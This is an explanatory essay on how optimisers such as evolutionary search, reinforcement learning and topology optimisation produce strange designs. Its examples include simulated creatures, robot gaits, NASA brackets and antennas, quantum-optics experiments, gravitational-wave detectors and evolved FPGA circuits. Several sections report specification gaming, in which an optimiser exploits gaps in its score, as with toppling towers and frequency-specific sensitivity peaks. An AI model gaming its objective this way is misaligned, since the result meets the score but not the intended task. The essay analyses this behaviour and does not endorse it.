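A person could hop or crawl across an empty room without getting in anyone's way, but people nearly always walk, either because they copy one another or because walking suits the human body. Researchers can add or remove a single requirement in a simulation, train the same body again and see whether its movement becomes more or less strange. Few other cases come so close to a controlled test of whether a missing constraint explains an alien output.

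### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved creatures built from connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. For walking, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some somersaulting to travel farther. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways.

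Sims then added a step before scoring. He switched off friction and the creature's own forces and waited until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, so a tower was already on the ground when its ten seconds started. The creatures that evolved under this rule still moved in many strange ways. Some crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms, while others shuffled or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

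Closing one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the next creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. They scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping.

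In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid on courses with gaps, hurdles and walls. The reward was mostly for forward speed, with a small bonus for each moment the humanoid stayed upright and small penalties for using force at its joints or straying from the middle of the track. It learned to jump gaps and steer round walls, but often with what the team called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". In the team's video, its arms flail as it runs. The reward put almost no constraint on the arms, so training did little to favour any particular way of holding them.

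Repeating the training with the same settings but a different random start often produced a different gait. Some gaits came with slower learning or a lower final score, probably because training had got stuck on a poor solution. Other differences had no effect on the score, so a gait that was strange in one of those ways was no improvement on an ordinary-looking one.

### The humanoid that slid on its hips

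In the usual humanoid test, a trial ends as soon as the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this rule, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground, the later penalties count against its good steps. *DeepMimic* (2018) adds that the early training data would consist mostly of bodies struggling on the ground. The rule also constrains posture by discouraging falls, since a fallen body gets no further reward.

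Sumeet Batra and his co-workers found out what the rule had been excluding. Their method, which Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) describe in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, looks for many gaits at once. It measures how much of the time each foot touches the ground:

m = (1/T) × Σ δ(t)

T is the number of time steps in the trial, and δ(t) is 1 if the foot is touching the ground at step t and 0 otherwise. Each gait has one value per foot, and the two values set its position on a grid. One jumping gait had the left foot down 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent. The search looks for the fastest gait for every cell. The researchers assumed that the cell where both values are zero had to stay empty, because a walker's feet must touch the ground at some point.

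Batra's team then removed the height rule to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The team told Dharna and colleagues that the movement looked rather like gliding. Each foot touched the ground close to 0 per cent of the time.

The team changed only the rule, so the rule explains why nobody had seen this gait before. Dharna and colleagues group this gait with exploits of faulty physics, but they describe no fault in the physics. A person can slide along a floor in much the same way, and some babies do so before they walk. Nothing in the simulation discouraged sliding, because simulated hips do not bruise or wear out.

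The search was meant to find a good gait for every cell, including the one where the feet stay off the ground, and Dharna and colleagues give no speed for the glide. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gliding is faster than running. A humanoid rewarded only for speed might have stayed on its feet even without the rule.

A six-legged robot had produced a similar surprise in 2015. Antoine Cully and his colleagues used evolutionary search to find the fastest gait for every combination of times its six feet could spend on the ground. They too expected walking with no foot contact to be impossible. Lehman and colleagues describe how the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Evolution and reinforcement learning are very different methods, so a quirk of either is unlikely to explain the results. Both teams had asked for movement at every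 level of foot contact, including none.

Cully's team wanted a large stock of strange gaits so that a robot with a broken leg or motor could try a few and find one that still worked. The search took less than two minutes. A gait that needs no feet is worth keeping for that purpose, although it would fail a test of upright walking.

### Making movement cost energy

Animals have to eat to move, but Sims's creatures were not penalised for effort. In 1994 he suggested scoring them instead on distance travelled divided by energy used. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested a similar idea on a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms. They rewarded it for moving straight ahead at a target speed and for staying up, and penalised it for using energy. The penalty at each moment was 0.04 × Σ(torque × joint speed),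 summed over its 12 motors. They gave it no animal movements to copy.

The team trained a separate controller for each of three speeds. To compare the results with animals of other sizes, they used the Froude number, v²/(g × h), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals of similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The animal figures in the table mark where gaits change.

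| Target speed | Gait the robot learned | Robot's Froude number | Sheep | Horses | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

The close match with sheep is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the target speeds and the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height. The main result is that training produced a suitable gait for each speed. Fu and colleagues also programmed the three gaits by hand and found that each was energy-efficient over only part of the speed range, which supports a physical explanation. The learned gaits worked on the real robot without further training, but at the highest speed it galloped for only a few seconds before switching to a bounce in which all four feet landed together.

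When the team removed the energy penalty, the robot tapped its feet very rapidly, which wasted energy and could have burned out real motors. This is good evidence that strange gaits come from missing constraints, because adding one penalty replaced a strange gait with a familiar one.

But the energy penalty was not enough by itself. The team had trained the robot on slightly bumpy ground. When it was trained on perfectly flat ground with the same penalty, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Trials also ended if the body sank below 28 centimetres, pitched forwards or backwards by more than about 11 degrees or rolled sideways by more than about 23. The controller could move each joint only a limited distance from its standing position. These limits ruled out anything like walking upside down, so the energy penalty only had to select among ways of moving upright on four feet.

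Training can get stuck on an unsuitable gait even when the objective is suitable. When Fu and colleagues trained one controller from scratch for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. They fixed this by first training the controller to copy the three separate controllers.

Terrain affects bodies as well as gaits. *The Effects of the Environment and Linear Actuators on Robot Morphologies* (2022) compares robots evolved to travel in a given direction on flat ground with robots evolved for the same task on rough ground. All eight measures of body shape differed significantly. The robots from rough ground looked more varied and complex, and tended to pull themselves along by gripping the hills with their limbs.

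Fu's formula multiplies torque by joint speed, so it counts no energy use when a robot holds a deep crouch with its joints still. Real muscles use energy even to hold a position, and they pull less strongly the faster they shorten. Simulated muscles that include both effects should discourage more of the postures that no animal would sustain. Limiting strength alone does much less. Sims limited the force at each joint according to the cross-section of the parts it connected, much as in real muscle, and many of his creatures still shuffled.

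### Copying recorded movement

Designers can also get natural movement by rewarding a body for resembling an example. DeepMimic compares the simulated body with a reference movement moment by moment and gives more reward for a closer match. It also gives a reward for the task itself. Adversarial motion priors, a method from 2021, train a second network to distinguish short stretches of recorded movement from the simulated body's, and the body earns reward when the network fails to do so. This means the body doesn't have to follow one recording in step. Both methods work rather like a KL penalty for departing from human behaviour.

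Imitation cannot show why people move as they do, since it would copy a limp as faithfully as a healthy stride. DeepMimic's characters include a dragon that imitates movements made by animators. Fu and colleagues add that a copied gait may look realistic without being efficient for the robot. Their own experiment is much more informative because the robot had no animal to imitate. It suggests that the order in which a four-legged animal moves its feet at a given speed is largely a solution to a physical problem. It does not settle how much of human movement, such as the way people carry their arms, has the same explanation.

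Both approaches are still in use. *Teaching a hexapedal robot to walk like a stick insect* (Azania, 2026) describes a six-legged robot that learned to mimic an insect's natural movement.

Some designers of humanoid robots write out the requirements themselves. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) describes a reward with eight parts. Following the planned steps accounted for 45 per cent of the reward, and smaller parts covered the body's height and orientation, among other things.

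*Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a simulated Booster K1 humanoid to ride a skateboard without an example of the movement. The researchers ended trials early to block ways of scoring well without skating. The humanoid learned to keep one foot on the board, push with the other and stay upright for hundreds of time steps. But it dragged the pushing foot forward close to the ground instead of swinging it as a person would. The researchers think this unnatural movement probably came from a reward they had added for keeping that foot near the ground, although they have not yet tested this by removing the reward.

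### Bodies that no animal has

In all the robot cases so far except the one on terrain, people chose the body. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) let a computer design it. They started with a soft rectangle, 20 by 14 centimetres, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle placed at random. The computer simulated the robot's movement, calculated how a small change to each hole and muscle would affect the robot's speed, then adjusted them all at once. Nine rounds of changes raised the speed from almost nothing to half a body length per second, in under 30 seconds on a laptop.

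From 100 random starts, the method reached an average speed of 0.45 body lengths per second. It repeatedly formed two or three legs by merging holes in the body into gaps. When the researchers fixed the muscles in random places and let only the shape change, the average fell to 0.31 and no legs appeared. When they fixed the shape and let only the muscle positions change, the average was 0.08.

The team cast one design in silicone and pumped air in and out to make it move. It travelled significantly farther than a robot built from an unoptimised design. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had coated the robot and the ground with cornstarch to match the simulator's friction and put rails on either side to keep it straight. They did not compare it with a robot designed by an engineer, so the test shows that the design worked but not that it was especially good.

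The robot has three legs, fins along its back, a flat face and holes all over (Northwestern University, 2023). The University of Vermont, where one of the researchers works, says that "no engineer would come up with such a robot." In Popular Science's *AI design for a ‘walking’ robot is a squishy purple glob*, Sam Kriegman, who led the work at Northwestern, says such robots look like no animal that has ever walked the earth.

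The legs are probably its most significant feature, as well as its most familiar. Nobody had asked for them, so their repeated appearance is evidence that legs are a good way for this kind of body to cross land. The holes may be much less significant, because the starting designs had enough of them to cover about 60 per cent of the body on average, and the score did not reward filling in harmless ones.

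Kriegman's group has since built sturdier machines. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes legs that each carry their own power, sensors and computer. A design algorithm searches for combinations of legs that move well, and people bolt them together. Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, reports that the assembled machines can run, find new ways of moving after losing a limb, and right themselves when someone flips them over. Ending a trial at the first fall makes sense for a humanoid that cannot get up, but it would keep researchers from seeing these machines right themselves, which is one of the most useful things they can do.

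## Which strange-looking designs worked when they were built?

The three-legged silicone robot walked, but nobody tested it against a robot an engineer had designed for the same job. Spacecraft parts allow a fairer test, because they have to meet a written specification and engineers test them before launch. Several very odd-looking parts have passed. Other well-known designs exist only in simulation, so nobody can yet tell whether the simulator left out something important.

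### Letting the computer place the material

An engineer who needs a light bracket usually starts from a familiar form, such as a plate with ribs, and adjusts its dimensions. Topology optimisation starts from a block of space instead. The engineer marks where bolts will hold the part, what forces will act on it and which regions must stay empty. The computer divides the remaining space into small cells, or voxels, and gives each cell e a density ρe between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then solves:

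minimise c = FᵀU, subject to K(ρ)U = F, Σ ve·ρe ≤ V and 0 ≤ ρe ≤ 1.

F lists the forces, U lists how far each point moves under them, and K describes the stiffness of the whole part. The compliance c measures how much the part gives under load, so a low value means a stiff part. The volume of each cell is ve, and V is the total amount of material allowed.

Densities between 0 and 1 let the computer make small changes and calculate whether each one helps, which it could not do if every cell had to be either full or empty. But a machine shop cannot make a cell that is 40 per cent aluminium. The standard remedy, called SIMP ("solid isotropic material with penalisation"), makes intermediate densities a bad bargain. It sets the stiffness of the material in a cell to:

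E(ρ) = Emin + ρ^p·(E0 − Emin)

E0 is the stiffness of the solid material, and Emin is a tiny number that keeps the equations solvable when a cell is empty. With the usual exponent, p = 3, a half-dense cell uses half the material of a solid cell but has only about an eighth of its stiffness. Two half-dense cells side by side therefore provide about a quarter of the stiffness of one solid cell for the same amount of material, so the search tends to fill one and empty the other.

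In each round, the computer works out how the part deforms and how much c would fall if each cell were slightly denser. It moves material from cells where that would help little to cells where it would help a lot, then repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times. The usual calculation overestimates the stiffness of a checkerboard pattern, in which solid cells touch only at their corners, so the search may fill the part with checkerboards. Programs prevent this by averaging over neighbouring cells.

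The results often look like bone because bone solves a similar problem in a similar way. A slender strut carries a load well when the load stretches or squeezes it along its length, whereas much of the material in the middle of a bent beam carries little of the load. The search therefore produces struts that follow the main lines of force and branch where those lines divide. Living bone also thickens where loads strain it and thins where they don't. Straight edges and flat plates are easier for people to draw, calculate and cut, but that ease isn't part of the objective. Cosmos' *Looking to improve aeroplanes, computer designs bird wing* reports that in the 1990s Mike Xie and Grant Steven calculated the best shape for an object hanging in air and got something practically identical to a cherry.

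### A wing that nobody has built

In 2017, Niels Aage and his colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark applied the method to a wing like a Boeing 777's, divided into 1.1 billion voxels. They fixed the outer shape, and the computer arranged the material inside. Conventional wings have fairly straight spars running along their length and straight ribs across them. The optimised wing had curved and diagonal ribs, with fine structures resembling the inside of a bird's beak.

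*Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) estimates that the design would weigh 2 to 5 per cent less than current wings and save about 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel a year per aeroplane. This improvement is valuable to an airline but small for such an unfamiliar structure, which suggests that conventional wings were already good. Aage told Cosmos that the wing would be very hard to build with current technologies, but he hoped that parts of it, such as the curved ribs, would give engineers new ideas.

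Engineers can use an idea from an optimised design without copying its whole shape. Researchers at the same university later optimised the deck of a suspension bridge, then redrew the result as a simpler design with curved steel plates inside. They estimated that the simpler design would cut the deck's weight by more than a quarter.

### NASA's brackets

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has had many such parts made. He calls them "evolved structures", although the software relies on topology optimisation. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) describes an early example, a bracket that holds a movable mirror on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket had a target mass of 0.2 kilograms and had to carry a 1.35-kilogram assembly through the jolt of a parachute opening. Its lowest natural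 frequency of vibration had to exceed 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooling equipment would not shake it.

A designer and a stress analyst spent two days on the problem and produced four versions. One engineer entered the same requirements into commercial software in about half an hour, and the software then ran for about an hour. A later presentation, *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023), gives the full figures.

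| Design | Mass | Lowest frequency | Maximum stress | Ready to manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, version 1 | 0.59 kg | 137 Hz | 26.3 MPa | Yes |
| Engineers, version 2 | 0.18 kg | 37 Hz | 189 MPa | Needed changes |
| Engineers, version 3 | 0.27 kg | 65 Hz | 103 MPa | Needed changes |
| Engineers, version 4 | 0.18 kg | 108 Hz | 60.7 MPa | No |
| Software, for milling | 0.20 kg | 147 Hz | 14.8 MPa | Yes |
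| Software, for 3D printing | 0.20 kg | 177 Hz | 11.2 MPa | Yes |

When the load stays the same, stiffness rises roughly with the square of this frequency, so the software's milled bracket was about five times as stiff as the engineers' third version. It also weighed a quarter less. The engineers' fourth version met the mass and vibration targets, but no workshop could easily make it. The software took the manufacturing method as an input, so it searched for shapes that a milling machine or printer could produce.

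These figures are predictions, but McClelland also had four versions of the software's bracket made. The three that his team shook vibrated within 3 per cent of the predicted frequency. The brackets generally failed at loads more than 200 per cent above the predictions. McClelland thinks the calculation was too cautious because it based the whole part's strength on the stress at a single point. The printed brackets were predicted to be stronger than the milled one, but they were weaker.

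The tests leave little doubt that the brackets work. The comparison with the engineers' versions is less reliable, because it covers only one part and two days of effort. McClelland, who did the stress analysis for those versions, was also promoting the new process. With another week, the engineers might have found a way to make something like their fourth version.

Later parts also saved weight. create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* describes an optical bench, the base that holds an instrument's optics in place, whose mass fell from 3.6 kilograms to about 600 grams. The software merged about ten parts into one, which a machine cut from a single block of aluminium. Some of the saving presumably came from removing the joints. By then NASA had applied the process about 60 times. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) lists Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's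 moon Titan, among the planned uses. *Text-to-Spaceship* (McClelland, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 McClelland's group had moved on from balloon brackets to full payload designs.

Engineers still check the shapes by eye. In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland warns that the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin. *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) describes a system, built by MIT researchers, that shows an engineer regions of the structure for comment while the algorithm is still generating it.

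### The antenna on Space Technology 5

A spacecraft antenna was one of the first evolved designs to be used outside the laboratory. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three 25-kilogram satellites that tested new equipment in orbit. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used evolutionary search to design an antenna that would fit in a space about 15 centimetres high and wide.

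Each antenna was encoded as a short program for bending wire. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length and thickness, and others turned the direction of the next piece about one of three axes. Some versions also let the wire branch. Mutation could change a length or an angle or insert a new instruction, and crossover swapped sections between two programs. A small change to one angle could therefore move all the wire beyond that bend. Nothing in the encoding favoured the regular coils and loops that people use.

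A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate, and the score penalised two faults. The first was reflecting too much power back into the radio. The limit was just under 1 per cent of the power at the transmitting frequency and 4 per cent at the receiving frequency. The second was a weak signal in the directions where a ground station might be. The team checked the signal at regular steps between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up, where the antenna had to radiate at least as strongly as one that spread its power evenly in all directions.

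The first successful designs had four identical arms, spaced a quarter turn apart. Then NASA changed the satellites' orbit, and the antenna also had to send some signal straight up. The four arms cancelled each other's signals in that direction, so the symmetry the team had imposed was now a problem. The researchers switched to a single arm, ran the search again and within about a month had new antennas that looked rather like bent paper clips.

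The conventional alternative was a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound round a common axis. In ground tests, two helices achieved an efficiency of 38 per cent, a helix paired with an evolved antenna achieved 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent. The evolved antenna also needed no extra circuit to coordinate the signals in its wires. Its designers estimated that designing it and making a first prototype took three person-months, compared with five for the helix.

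The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and completed their mission on 30 June. Each carried one evolved antenna and one helix, under foam covers that made the two look nearly identical. The flight showed that the evolved antenna could survive a launch and serve on a working spacecraft. The evidence that it was better than the helix comes from the ground tests, because every satellite flew with both. NASA later used evolved antennas on a spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere.

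### Wireless chips with unreadable layouts

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has done something similar with the metal patterns on wireless chips. These patterns carry high-frequency signals between transistors, combine their power and pass it to an antenna. Designers normally choose a known shape, such as a coil or a pair of coupled lines, and tune its dimensions. The Princeton group divides the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of 16 by 16 squares allows 2^256 layouts, or about 10^77.

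Simulating a layout is slow, so the group trained a neural network on many simulated layouts to predict how a new one would affect a signal, and a search algorithm used these faster predictions. This again risks selecting for errors, because the search may select a layout only because its predicted performance is too high. A full simulation of the selected layout can catch such an error, and measuring a finished chip is a stronger test. The group published the method in 2024 and has measured fabricated amplifiers that work over a wide range of frequencies.

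The layouts look like random blotches. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional ones, and that human designers still have to correct some of the tool's mistakes. A simulator can calculate the current in every square, but there is no explanation of what each region is for, just as a spectator cannot give a purpose for each move in a 20-move solution to a Rubik's cube. An engineer can verify such a chip without that explanation, but would probably find it hard to modify.

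### Ten dimensions from two crystals

In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Anton Zeilinger's physics group, wrote a program called MELVIN to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light that share a single quantum state. Dharna and colleagues include his account of the program. MELVIN randomly combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other parts from a virtual toolbox and calculated the resulting state. Whenever an arrangement produced useful entanglement, MELVIN added it to the toolbox as a single part that it could use in later designs.

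Krenn explains the dimension of entanglement with colours. If two photons are always both red or both green, their entanglement has two dimensions, and adding blue makes three. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. He expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later he found that the program had reached ten.

After several days of discussion, Krenn and Zeilinger worked out how. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second one did, and both possibilities existed in a quantum superposition. The program had lined up the paths so that the photons seemed to have passed through both crystals. This made the crystal they came from another property that could be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had used the same trick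 in a famous 1991 experiment, which Krenn did not know about, but nobody had applied the trick to this kind of entanglement.

The program had exceeded the limit of nine that Krenn took for granted, which was a mistake about what two crystals could do. The lens design with a lens more than 20 metres thick had also broken an assumed limit, but that was a limit people needed.

The explanation proved more useful than the ten-dimensional state. Krenn's group extended the trick by hand and counted the ways of combining crystals in larger experiments. The counts were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, and an online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. They are the numbers of ways to divide all the lines between 2, 4, 6 or 8 points into sets that each pair off every point. For example, four points have six lines, which split into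 three such sets in only one way: AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC.

The group translates experiments into graphs, in which a point stands for a photon's path and a line for a crystal that can send photons down two paths. A set of lines that joins each point to exactly one other is one way for every detector to receive a photon. Physicists can therefore answer a question about an experiment by solving the equivalent question about a graph. Several laboratories have since observed effects predicted from the graphs, and Scientific American reports that other teams have run experiments that MELVIN identified.

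Krenn's later programs search the graphs directly. One of them, PyTheus, starts with a graph with every possible connection and adjusts the connections until the experiment gives the desired state. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed a method in 1993, and the program's version looked nothing like it. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The program had used an idea from another area of optics, and its design was simpler than Zeilinger's. In December 2024, Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked.

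### Gravitational-wave detectors on paper

Krenn also worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on a much larger instrument. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and compares the returning beams. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, estimates that people have tried about ten fundamentally different detector layouts in 60 years.

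*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) describes a search over a far larger set. The search started with a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by mirrors. A perfectly transparent mirror has no effect, so the computer can remove a part by gradually making it transparent. It can therefore choose a layout by adjusting numbers, as topology optimisation does with density. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers. The search ran a thousand optimisations in parallel, simplified the best results and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

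The score rewarded sensitivity at 100 frequencies and penalised light intense enough to damage the optics. With fewer frequencies, the search exploited the score by placing very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the frequencies tested, regardless of sensitivity in between.

For a fair comparison, the team also used a computer to tune the dimensions of Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors, for each target. More than 50 of the new layouts still did better than the tuned Voyager.

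| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over Voyager as planned | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| After neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

These are peak values. On average, the best design for neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many events, although Caltech Experimental Gravity gives a figure of about 50. When the team simplified this design enough to explain it, its sensitivity halved, which would cut the volume by a factor of eight.

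Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs "looked like alien things or AI things" and lacked symmetry and beauty. It took months to understand one design, which sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The ring seems to reduce quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the idea. That gain is much smaller than those in the table, but it would have let LIGO survey a third to a half more space.

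Every figure in the table compares one simulated detector with another, and the simulations left out some important noise. The score for the main designs did not include noise from small thermal movements in the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for the simplified designs, they found it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between light mirrors. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. Even then, the general-purpose design would need better coatings to reach its full sensitivity at low frequencies.

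Nobody has built any of the new layouts, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity. Some of the beam splitters in these layouts would have to match the design to within about 0.1 per cent. The group suggests first testing the main ideas in a small prototype at Caltech, which would be exposed to the noise that the simulator ignores, including any that nobody had thought of.

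## Which strange designs relied on something nobody had ruled out?

Nobody has yet tested the gravitational-wave detectors against the noise that their simulator left out. Engineers can avoid that problem by testing every candidate on real equipment from the start, as a few electronics researchers did in the 1990s. But the resulting designs can depend on anything in the laboratory that affects their score, including things a finished product cannot rely on.

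### A circuit that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they connected. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any circuit.

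The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought 100 such cells could not tell the tones apart.

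*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search that began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each of two tones in random order and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The score was essentially the difference between the two averages, so even a tiny improvement counted. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was a digital 1 or 0 had failed.

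The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied the input to the output. By generation 2,800 only some rapid glitches remained, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson thought some of the intermediate output waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The run took two to three weeks.

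To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold cells at a constant value, keeping each change that did no harm. That left 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of these constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell spent months analysing the circuit. They found that it measured how long each pulse of the input lasted, and settled its output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. But they couldn't detect any activity in the circuit during the pulse. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged. The unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, which explains why those cells mattered. Neither a simulation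 of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips worked.

### Other temperatures, other chips

The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the physical properties of its parts, which change with temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C, centred on 31°C, in which it had evolved. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

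When Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley note in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the circuit also did worse on other chips of the same model.

The manufacturer later discontinued the chip, which held up this kind of research for nearly two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the research on a modern chip. They first designed a simple oscillator by hand, and it worked on four chips of the same model at frequencies within 6 per cent of each other. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely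 different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped.

This was only one evolved circuit, but comparing it with the hand-made oscillator is still useful. Neither circuit had a clock, but the evolved one probably depended on differences between the chips that the hand-made one tolerated.

### What the rules of digital design are for

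A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. Its output normally swings fully high or fully low, and designers can treat these two states as 1 and 0 only if they follow certain rules. Signals must have time to settle before the next part of the circuit reads them, and a clock usually sets when that reading happens. A signal may loop back and affect its own source only at those times. Designers also divide a circuit into modules that influence each other only through specified connections. Thompson's circuit had no clock, no modules and many uncontrolled loops.

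*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) describes such rules as simplifications that make design tractable for people. Without them, a designer would have to calculate how every piece of metal and silicon affects every other. An evolutionary search can do without these rules because it only has to measure what each circuit does.

But the rules also protect people who buy the chip. Gordon and Bentley explain that if a design obeys them, the manufacturer can guarantee it will behave the same way on every chip of that type, over a stated range of temperatures and voltages. When Thompson dropped the rules, he lost this guarantee as well as the help they give designers. His score could not make up for the lost guarantee, because it was measured on only one corner of a single chip, in one room.

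He knew this and proposed to restore the protection by testing candidates under varied conditions. He later continued the evolution on five chips at once, held at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. The circuits became somewhat robust in four of five cases.

In another experiment, Thompson and Layzell again varied the conditions, and also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and this time an ordinary digital simulator, which doesn't model the quirks of a particular chip, reproduced its behaviour exactly, although nobody had required the circuit to follow digital logic. The researchers changed both the conditions and the available parts, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. It does suggest that some conventions of digital design are good ways to meet a requirement that the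 first experiment left out. The new circuit still produced many brief stray signals, and Thompson suspected that no human designer would have arrived at it.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steadily repeating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he hoped to do without one. He plugged ten transistors into a board of computer-controlled electronic switches, so that the search could connect them in any way.

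Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, published in 2002, describe the scoring. For a signal with frequency f above 60 Hz:

score = a + k × (fmin/fmax) × (ftarget − |ftarget − f|)

When the frequency f was 60 Hz or below, the score was just a, the strength of the output. The computer averaged a and f over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, 2 milliseconds in all. The lowest and highest sampled frequencies were fmin and fmax, the target frequency ftarget was 25 kHz, and k was a constant.

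The last bracket reaches its maximum of 25,000 when f is on target, and falls to 20,000 if f is 5 kHz too high or too low. The ratio fmin/fmax is 1 for a steady signal and ½ if the highest frequency is twice the lowest. An oscillator running steadily at 25 kHz therefore gets the maximum score for everything except strength. So does a circuit that only amplifies a 25 kHz signal from somewhere else, as long as that signal stays steady for 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles.

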